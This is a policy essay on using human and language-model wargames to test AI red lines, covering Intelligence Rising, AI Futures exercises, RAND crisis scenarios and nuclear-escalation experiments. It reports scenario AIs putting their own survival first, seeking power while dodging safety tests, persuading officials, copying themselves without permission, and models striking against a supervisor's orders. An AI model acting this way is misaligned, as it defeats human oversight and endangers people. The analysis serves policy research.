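The turn below is invented, including all the numbers, but it follows the game's rules.

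It is 2030 in the game. The United States and China have agreed that nobody will work on the last level until scientists can show it is safe, and Alphabet and Tencent have endorsed the treaty. The two governments spent only one policy action on inspections. Alphabet's players suspect that Tencent is already cheating. They could use an action to ask for more inspectors, but they consider telling everyone they are working on medical AI while secretly moving half their researchers to the forbidden project.

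The facilitator now asks each team in secret whether it will comply, and indicates how easy it would be to cheat. This depends on how much effort went into verification. Since the governments did little, the facilitator rules that inspectors will catch a cheat on a roll of 1 or 2 with an ordinary die. Alphabet's players think they have a 25 per cent chance of winning the game if they comply. If they cheat, they expect a 60 per cent chance if nobody catches them and none otherwise:

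4/6 × 60 = 40 per cent

They cheat, and the inspectors miss it. But China's team has used one of its own secret actions to hack Alphabet. The facilitator compares the two teams' cyber power, lets China roll the dice, and tells its players what they have found. China can now expose, copy or attack the project.

If the governments had done more and inspectors had caught cheats on any roll from 1 to 4, Alphabet's chance of winning by cheating would have fallen to 20 per cent, and its players would have done better to comply. The facilitator's choice of odds therefore determined whether Alphabet would gain by breaking the treaty. No company or government knows the real odds of being caught, or can learn them from a game.

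### Three facilitators' recollections

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025) summarises 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Its evidence comes from the three people who ran the games, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and write the article.

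A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator their own notes to reread. The facilitators then separately listed what policymakers should know, what recurred in the games, and how their views had changed. Afterwards, they grouped and discussed their answers together.

The facilitators had filled in a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they had to rely on memory for many of the others, in some cases after almost four years. The form asked how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements between states. The article does not publish these ratings and uses phrases such as "in quite a few games", which could mean five or fifteen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their method is subjective and that the facilitators influenced one another.

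At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most players were from Europe and North America. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be especially interested in the risks of AI. Players like these are probably more willing than real executives to honour a safety agreement, which makes their cheating more worrying. However, they have also read a lot about AI races and may act out what they expect to happen.

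### Races, theft and attacks

When research was public, the technology companies almost always raced each other. They recruited each other's staff and focused on making AI more capable. Those closest to the last level either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In most games, governments joined the race by backing companies, and in a large minority they competed directly, often after taking over a company.

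Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights and research secrets among the most common events in the game. Victims often discovered the theft only near the end of the game, too late to recover their lead. A red line that lets a few trusted developers keep a dangerous model under safeguards would therefore also need to set standards for computer security.

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the last level, but military conflict never led to a better ending. These attacks fit the sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts. They don't support its prediction of deterrence, because the article doesn't describe any leader who gave up a project for fear of an attack.

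The facilitators also thought that building up cyber power destabilised the world more than building up armies did. They suggest this may be because teams arm in public but can prepare cyberattacks in secret. If so, this is another argument for red lines that outsiders can observe. The evidence is weak, though, because the facilitators decide how much each action reduces stability.

### Why agreements held or failed

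Avin and colleagues found that teams agreed more easily if they began cooperating early, if the players were inclined to cooperate, or if everyone recognised a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe technology close to completion. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had a similar effect on the governments that signed the September 2026 statement, although they agreed on much less than a treaty.

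Teams that left negotiations until the end of the game usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or to build the last technology together, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated. There are far too few of these games to estimate how often real states would cheat, but they show that people will break a promise made an hour earlier, even when many of them care about AI safety and nothing real is at stake.

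Prospects were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on rigorous verification. Players rarely prioritised auditing the companies. Governments that acted firmly on safety early in a game sometimes lost interest later, which suggests that a red line needs an institution to maintain it after the politicians who negotiated it have moved on.

Some agreements failed because the losers feared what the winner would do next. A government that expects to lose its independence has little reason not to attack. The facilitators came to believe that a treaty should also guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. This idea is useful because most proposed red lines focus on what states must not build. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit it is unclear how anyone could make the winner keep such a promise.

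No team delayed releasing the last technology because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams paused development before reaching the last level, and those games often ended better. A red line may therefore be easier to respect while the last technology is still some way off.

The format of the game could also explain this finding. The game is nearly over when a team has to make this choice, so the team gains nothing by waiting, and after several hours the players presumably want to see what happens. Real companies expect to exist next year and have to live with the results. OpenAI, for example, did delay its largest training run after the Hugging Face incident. The finding is a good reason to distrust a promise to stop at the last moment, but it doesn't prove that companies would never stop.

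### What the designers built in

Some of the game's results follow largely from its rules. For example, the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and they later reported that governments were usually slow to react.

| Pattern in the games | What the rules or facilitator contributed | What it tells someone drafting a red line |
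|---|---|---|
| Governments react late | Companies cause problems unless governments act first | Very little |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily than the United States does | American attempts have to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or the courts | Very little |
| American elections disrupt agreements | There is an election every two turns, which dice help to decide | New leaders may drop a predecessor's agreement, since players chose to do this themselves |
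| Losing access to chips slows AI without stopping it | The facilitator decides how much research slows down | Little about real controls on chips |
| Teams cheat on agreements | The facilitator offers the choice and says how easy it is | Signing does not ensure compliance, but the rate of cheating means little |
| Nobody delays the last technology | The game is about to end | Last-minute promises to stop may not hold |

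Players' decisions are generally better evidence than the consequences the facilitator gives them. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people tried to forecast what the parties to a conflict would decide. Experts and novices did very badly when they imagined themselves in someone else's position, but groups who acted out the conflict together were much more accurate. These results support watching what players choose, but they don't support the odds the facilitator assigns.

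Even the choices depend on who is playing. Teams playing the Chinese government tended to give safety a high priority and were at least as careful as the American teams. But these players were mostly Westerners, and the facilitators doubted whether the most confident players portrayed their roles most accurately. The games therefore do not show that Beijing would respect a limit on AI.

The facilitators also say that running the game made them much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if Western states kept their autonomy. The game is a limited basis for such a large change of mind, because they had partly written its world themselves. They had deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously, but by 2024 they thought this pace had proved surprisingly accurate.

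Researchers could separate the players' behaviour from the designers' assumptions by repeating the game with different rulings. If teams cheated about as often whether inspectors were likely or unlikely to catch them, the chosen odds of detection would matter less. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other groups to design and run their own games so that researchers could compare the lessons.

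### Which type of game could test a red line?

Elizabeth Bartels, a wargaming researcher who has worked at the RAND Corporation, distinguishes four types of game that can inform policy:

- **System exploration** draws out what experts believe about how a problem works. They might act out, for example, who would be the first to learn that a model had copied itself without permission.
- **Alternative conditions** compares decisions under different circumstances, such as the same crisis with and without international inspectors.
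- **Innovation** looks for new options, such as a penalty that nobody has yet proposed.
- **Evaluation** judges what players do against a fixed standard, for example whether companies that obey a draft rule still end up building the system it was meant to prevent.

An evaluation game is best suited to testing a proposed red line. Combining it with an alternative-conditions game would make the results more convincing, because researchers could then judge whether the players would have behaved the same way without the rule. Intelligence Rising fits neither type well. It is mainly educational, a purpose that Bartels, Drezner and Predd list separately in *Building a Broader Evidence Base for Defense Acquisition Policymaking*. Its players also write their own agreements instead of testing someone else's draft.

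Bartels and colleagues also describe a game about a real policy, the Pentagon's "middle tier", a faster way to buy weapons that should be ready within five years. Nine RAND experts spent a day deciding how to buy seven weapons programmes and put five of them on the fast track. In several cases, they split a large, complex programme into parts that would fit the new rules. The policy was so new that there was little data on how officials used it, but the game showed a likely response.

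AI developers might respond to a red line in the same way. If a treaty banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, players acting as developers might train several smaller models and combine them, or move the extra computation to a stage that the treaty didn't count as training. Lawyers could close these gaps before the treaty took effect. The players' workarounds would be useful even if the game represented world politics poorly, because an engineer could check whether each one would work.

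Such a game, played by nine experts, might reveal that developers would split their training runs, but it could not show whether a government should set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations or 10<sup>25</sup>. Bartels and colleagues warn that games are not a good way to estimate "point solutions" or test minor changes in policy, and are better for understanding the broad effects of large changes.

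A government that commissions a game should therefore ask how a developer would get around a particular clause, rather than whether red lines work in general. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises decision-makers that focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses, while broad ones mostly produce topics for further study. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, says wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain how and why an outcome came about.

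### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* forecast, runs a tabletop exercise about a shorter and more dramatic period. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler describes taking part in one run. About a dozen people played roles such as the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months.

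In Intelligence Rising, AI progress depends partly on what the teams research. In the run Adler describes, AI improved at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, a forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The exercise can therefore only show what people might do if AI developed that quickly. It cannot test whether the forecast is right, or whether a limit would come too early or too late.

The exercise also has someone play the AI, whereas in Intelligence Rising a dice roll at the end determines whether an AI is safe. Adler took this role and rolled dice to learn the AI's values. The AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Having an AI player makes the exercise more useful for behaviour-based red lines, since that player can try to get around a rule. But Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than a human player, so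 a rule that survives the exercise might still fail in reality.

Another participant published an account of two runs in which one government badly wanted to stop AI development. In one, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, the pause succeeded, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was competent and worried, and would accept neither the risk of extinction nor American dominance, and the AIs won easily.

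The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and influence abroad, and if talks failed it could go back to winning the race. China was therefore willing to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of the United States to support it. In the other run, China had nothing to offer an American government that didn't take the danger seriously.

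These runs support the objection that a red line without the leading powers binds the wrong states. But each version was run only once, which is very little evidence, and the results depended heavily on the premises. The first run assumed an American government that wanted a pause, which is the main thing supporters of a treaty lack. The second began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and one of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. A further run could start several years earlier and let the countries that supply chipmaking equipment try to use their influence.

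In the run where China led, the AI sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which the AI avoided. A red line that forbids only flagrant acts, such as sabotage, could have the same weakness. The participant also reported that AIs could gain control early through persuasion, because every important person needed an AI adviser and the AIs exploited conflicts between people. But the participant was unsure whether real AIs would be so persuasive, since the players and the facilitator decide how persuasive AIs are in a tabletop exercise.

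One participant in the exercise, which can last more than six hours, wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but the results seemed to depend on whatever quick rulings the person running the game had time to make.

Some insights from the game do not depend on the referee's decisions. In the run with the worried Chinese government, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If those factories added 3 per cent to the world's stock of AI chips each month and an attack destroyed two-thirds of that stock, a month's production would add 9 per cent to what remained. A treaty that allowed attacks on forbidden data centres would therefore need a plan for protecting and monitoring the factories afterwards.

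## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

Crisis exercises begin after something has gone wrong, and players must quickly agree on what a government should do. A game of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, begins years before the most advanced AI exists, so teams have time to prevent a disaster. Since 2025, researchers have run several crisis exercises with officials in the United States and Europe. These offer useful evidence about what officials would need if someone crossed a red line, but no organisation appears to have published results from an exercise that tests a particular AI red line.

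### RAND's "Day After" method

The American research organisation RAND developed its "Day After" method more than twenty years ago and now uses it for crises involving AI. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports it has run hundreds of simulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a two-hour session for which players need no preparation:

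1. Ten to 16 players take the roles of the US president's senior national security officials. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor.
2. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and decide what to recommend to the president.
3. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players receive another briefing and revise their advice.
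4. The facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions in hindsight. Some groups also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis.

Note-takers record which judgements the discussion depended on and which abilities and plans the players wished the government had. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several sessions on the same crisis.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second briefing does not depend on what the players recommended in the first. This avoids a problem with Intelligence Rising, where the facilitator's rulings shape what happens next. But it also means the exercise cannot show whether the players' advice would have worked.

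### An attack by an unknown culprit

Four groups played RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

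The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

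The players considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for Chinese help in searching the world's networks. They also found waiting for better evidence unattractive, saying that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, including disruptive preventive measures. An unexplained attack could therefore lead a government to act forcefully against the wrong target.

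RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so players were bound to discuss it, and the fact that they did reveals little. The responses they chose for each suspect are more informative, because nothing in the scenario required those responses to conflict. But only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. They made up all of one group, while another had one official and eleven analysts. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between sessions, so the four runs were not exact repeats.

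### Red lines when nobody can name the culprit

Governments cannot punish anyone for crossing a red line if they do not know who did it. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, they could not tell at first which kind of red line someone had crossed. The damage in Los Angeles could have come from a state breaking a use-based ban on attacking infrastructure with AI, or from an AI system breaking a behaviour-based ban on spreading without permission. In the second case there might be no hostile state to punish, although somebody must have built the agents or set them running. The players wanted a way to find out who that was, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

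Poor attribution also weakens deterrence. In the invented example about sabotage of AI projects, a state held back if the chance of an attack in response was above 25 per cent. Suppose its rivals would respond to 80 per cent of the breaches they could trace, but could trace only a quarter of all breaches:

0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent

The state would then cross the line, even though its rivals were serious about enforcing it.

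Governments could get better at tracing AI agents, but the players thought they would probably need help from AI companies, which employ most of the specialists, and from the owners of affected networks, who hold much of the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in was an easier case because the agents belonged to a known company, OpenAI, and METR could work out afterwards roughly how many took part. Investigators might have no such information about an agent running on a downloaded model in a rented data centre.

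The players identified several steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the incident, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. A treaty could also require every member to take such steps, and to preserve its records, as soon as AI agents started spreading across borders without permission, leaving punishment until after an investigation.

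The chemical weapons inspectorate has used a similar division of labour in Syria. From 2014, its fact-finding mission established whether someone had used chemical weapons, but did not say who had. A joint investigation with the UN did name culprits, and in 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. The inspectorate's members then set up a separate team to identify those responsible. Members of an AI treaty could expect similar disputes over blame, but they would not have to settle them before containing the danger.

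Chatham House found a comparable problem in the response to COVID-19, arguing that disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and the search for someone to blame prevented countries from seeing the pandemic as a shared threat. It therefore counts crises with contested origins among those least likely to produce good international rules. An AI disaster that each side blames on the other could drive governments further apart, which is a reason for caution about the hope that a disaster would bring them together.

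All four groups in the Robot Insurgency exercises wanted the United States to set up a private channel to China before any such crisis. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could serve this purpose if the two governments rehearse using it. It would also need to work when ordinary networks fail. One group pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

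### A claim the players could not check

Even if everyone knows who may have crossed a line, they may disagree about whether it was crossed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold amounting to AGI and asks the government for support.

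Players had to judge whether these claims were true, and their advice also depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected AGI to give the first country to build it a decisive advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

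A treaty that banned "AGI" without defining it would probably divide officials in the same way, with each side interpreting the word to suit the policy it already preferred. But because all six groups faced a contested threshold, the exercise cannot show how much a precise definition would have helped. Even with one, players with different fears might still have disagreed about what to do.

### FlowGPT in three European countries

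*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the Day After method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

In the crisis, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone can download its weights. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer but has no comparable way to control copies of the new model.

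To act against FlowGPT, cabinet members had to admit that the government had made a mistake and accept the economic and political damage from opposing a company it had promoted. This matters for any red line that relies on a developer's home country for enforcement, because the country with the most power over a company may also have the most to lose by using that power. The players also could not reliably measure the model's risks themselves, so they had to depend on the developer's assessment, which might be biased.

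Officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. Shamir and colleagues therefore list escalation thresholds, agreed in advance, among the priorities for governments. As a hypothetical example, a cabinet might agree to meet within two hours if AI-enabled attacks close five hospitals in one day. Ministers would then not have to debate what counts as a crisis during the attacks.

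The debates are good evidence that governments need some threshold, but not that it should be five hospitals rather than two or twenty. Any clear number would have ended the argument, even one that was much too high. To choose a sensible number, a government would need to know how quickly real attacks spread and how much damage they do, but the exercise's designers invented both the speed and the damage. The thresholds the officials wanted would also start a response rather than forbid anything, so they are closer to the alarm in the September 2026 statement than to a red line.

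The format may also exaggerate the demand, because a Day After exercise encourages players to identify what the government lacks and they do not have to pay for anything they request. A good test of the request would be to give half the groups a threshold and measure how long each group takes to start responding. If the groups with a threshold argued instead about whether the attacks had met it, the threshold would have saved little time.

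Officials would also need to know what to do once a threshold had been met. In a different crisis exercise, held in Washington in April 2025, players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). One participant complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

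Chatham House recommends that governments agree on red lines for specific crises and attach a procedure to each. For example, signs that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could oblige states to share reports about the threat. It also recommends that diplomats draft whole agreements in advance. Before the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration, an American-led draft had been ready for years, and this sped up the final agreement. Negotiators could do the same for AI, and the European exercises suggest they should, because players found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had started.

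### AI in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, held a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025 about AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attacks, advise commanders and transmit their orders. More than 60 people took part. IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists participants including senior military officers, a former American arms control negotiator, and staff from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir.

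*AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes four imaginary worlds that participants discussed. Two have clear red lines. In one, nuclear forces use AI widely, but it may not recommend or change nuclear targets on its own. In the other, states keep AI out of targeting, decisions and high-level intelligence, and use it for support work such as maintenance. The third world has no common limits. In the fourth, the United States and China restrain themselves, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not.

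Participants in the IST workshop considered worlds with and without red lines. They answered questions such as which events could lead to each world, what its biggest risks were, and which safeguards might help, but they did not play through a crisis. IST had decided beforehand that the worlds with shared red lines would be fairly stable and the others unstable, and it asked participants not to "fight the scenario". The workshop therefore provides no evidence that red lines make nuclear war less likely.

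The scenarios can still reveal gaps in a rule. The real US-Chinese statement of 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a ban on AI recommending targets would go much further. In the most restrictive world, states define "critical function" differently, and officers under time pressure gradually come to depend on AI that filters their intelligence. IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, said that AI was "poised to seep into" many real command systems. Such dependence, like the gradual automation of AI research, may develop without any single step looking like a breach.

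*AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (Institute for Security and Technology, December 2025) concluded that no existing framework credibly verifies AI in military systems. It called for wargames designed specifically for nuclear command to test AI advisers under pressure. Such a game could put officers in the most restrictive world during a missile alert and record whether they still questioned the software's advice.

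### Has anyone tested a red line?

The closest candidate among human-played exercises is a rule-testing method from Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University. They presented it in Geneva on 7 July 2026, at a session listed by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) says that players test whether a policy or treaty clause holds up under pressure from opponents, splits between allies and sudden shocks. The players do not all need to take part at the same time, so people in distant countries can join.

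The organisers argue that ordinary tabletop exercises rehearse operational decisions, and that no equivalent method exists for testing the rules themselves. They are right that rules need their own tests, but they overstate the gap. RAND's game about the Pentagon's faster way of buying weapons tested how officials would use a new rule. The organisers' announcement describes the purpose of their method but doesn't report how any AI red line performed.

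In one AI Futures exercise, an American-led pause succeeded. The exercise resembled the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor reported that *Plan A* proposes a temporary pause in frontier research by the United States and China. But the exercise gave little evidence about whether the wording of an agreement would restrain a government that did not want a pause.

### The same crisis under three rules

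A single game can influence policy. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and contributed to doubts in Washington that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started. However, one game cannot show whether a different rule would have led to a different ending. To test this, Rautenbach recommends experimental wargaming, in which researchers simplify a game, change one feature and play it dozens or even hundreds of times. Rautenbach notes that the IST workshop was not of this type.

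Researchers could test a red line by keeping the crisis the same and changing only the rule. The crisis and rules below are invented.

An American company's AI agents turn up on 40 computers abroad. The company says that the owners agreed to this. In the next turn, 15 owners deny it, and the company learns that it will lose a large contract if it shuts the agents down. Separate teams play the company, the American and Chinese governments, and the Netherlands, which could withhold chipmaking equipment. Researchers assign each group at random to one version:

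| Version | Rule in force | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Precise line | No AI system may copy itself onto a computer without permission from both the system's operator and the computer's owner | Whether a clear definition leads to faster action, and how the company tries to get around it |
| Vague line | AI systems must remain under meaningful human control | Whether governments agree that there has been a breach |
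| No line | None | What the teams would have done anyway |

Both rules need the same penalty. For example, the American government might have 48 hours to shut the agents down before other states stop supplying chipmaking equipment. If only the precise rule had a penalty, researchers could not tell whether players were responding to the wording or the penalty. Each group should play only once, because people who know how the crisis develops would make different choices the second time.

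In every session, note-takers would record whether the company kept the agents running, how long each government took to declare a breach, whether the governments agreed, and what they did about it. They would also record whether anyone punished a team that had followed the rule. They should count unauthorised copies even in the version without a red line, which would otherwise have no breaches by definition. They should also record the players' reasons. An article in War on the Rocks argues that much of a wargame's value lies in how players reach their decisions, particularly if researchers can run it only once or twice.

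This crisis favours the precise rule because the rule forbids unauthorised copying. A fair test would also include a crisis in which the agents trick the owners into giving permission. The company could then argue that it had obeyed the precise rule, while the other teams could more easily call the agents' behaviour a loss of human control. If players acted quickly in the first crisis but let the company escape in the second, this would support the objection that a precise line can miss the danger. It would also show the drafters that they need to define permission more carefully.

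Researchers could test how much attribution matters by telling only some groups who owns the agents. RAND is considering something similar. Smith and colleagues say future players of Robot Insurgency may be able to trace the attack quickly. If a precise rule helped only when the culprit was known, governments would have good reason to spend more on tracing agents before negotiating the rule's wording.

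Organisers could also vary where the line lies, for example by forbidding the first unauthorised copy in some sessions and the hundredth in others. The results might show that governments ignored a breach involving one computer but acted on one involving a hundred. They could not show which limit was safer, but drafters who still wanted the stricter one would know that they could not rely on ministers to enforce it, and might make the first response automatic.

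The main obstacle is the number of players. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises about an AI-generated virus with 119 participants, or about 12 per session. Ten sessions for each of the three rules would require about 360 people and would reliably detect only large differences. If eight groups out of ten acted under the precise rule and four out of ten under the vague one, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Adding the crisis about deception and the comparison between known and unknown owners would make twelve versions and require about 1,440 people. A sensible approach would be to begin with the three basic versions, using analysts for most sessions and saving the few available ministers and generals for the final ones.

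## Wargames played by language models

Testing even a few versions of a red line on people would take hundreds of players. Researchers can use language models as the players instead. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) expects models to play hundreds of games in hours, while human teams would need months to play dozens.

The value of a wargame played by language models as evidence depends on who would make the real decision. If a government plans to let an AI system advise on military action, the game is fairly direct evidence, because a similar system is playing. If the government wants to know how a rival's leaders would react to a treaty, the model is standing in for those leaders, and the game is informative only if the model chooses as they would.

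### What models offer that people cannot

Unlike a person, a model can play the same crisis repeatedly without remembering it, which suits experiments that change one condition at a time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised the only country with nuclear weapons. Each received the same history of nine increasingly hostile rounds and chose one action for the tenth. Only the language of the prompt changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The experiment is well controlled, but the effect of language is also a reason for caution about using models to represent ministers, whose decisions about nuclear war would presumably not depend on the language used.

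Models also write down reasons for their decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected about 780,000 words of reasoning from simulated nuclear crises, roughly three times the length of the recorded discussions among President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Researchers can search these texts for misunderstandings and excuses, although League and Dawson warn that models sometimes misreport their reasoning.

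### The experiments of 2024

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises one of two early experiments that set the pattern for later work. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries. Every turn, each country chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

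All five models escalated conflicts in hard-to-predict ways, and some games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive and least predictable. It was also the only model not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. Fujimoto and Benz use such results to argue for arms control on military AI, and campaigners use them to support a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz also cite an experiment in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, so a written prohibition may not be enough to restrain a model.

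*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. Both the experts and the models advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for only eight. When the models simulated a discussion between six advisers, the advisers rarely disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

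The experiment also included a set of presidential priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Adding them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, perhaps because of the first two. The result shows that an instruction to avoid escalation can fail when combined with other goals. Developers have long since replaced all the models in both experiments.

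### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which also have newer successors. They led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move.
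2. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
3. The program revealed both actions at once. Occasionally it replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the side responsible.
4. The side that had escalated further generally gained territory. A big enough lead won the game.

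At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. A developer who tested it only in open-ended crises might have thought it safe. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the scenarios may have caused part of the change.

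All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a smaller nuclear action or a final warning into a full attack. GPT-5.2 would therefore not have broken a behaviour-based red line that only forbade AI to choose all-out nuclear war, even though its choices had brought the world within one accident of it. A safer red line would also forbid AI to take the earlier steps.

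### Why did the models escalate?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that training texts make language models less likely to de-escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

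League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggest that the rules of the game may be responsible instead. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let each side set its own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

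They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. They therefore don't know whether the goals or the format explains the difference from his results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one crisis, varying only the goals and the format.

Payne's scoring gives their explanation some support, because a model that made a concession would usually have lost ground and no game could end in a negotiated settlement. Payne offers other possible reasons for the lack of concessions, such as the models' training, and both kinds of explanation may be partly right. Either way, "used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games" describes a model playing under particular rules, and a government should not read it as the chance that the same model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

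### Strikes on civilian targets

The laws of war already contain a red line against deliberately attacking civilians. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, which their developers have since replaced, would respect it. Each model played 30 games of 14 turns, in which its copies ran six countries in an air war. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

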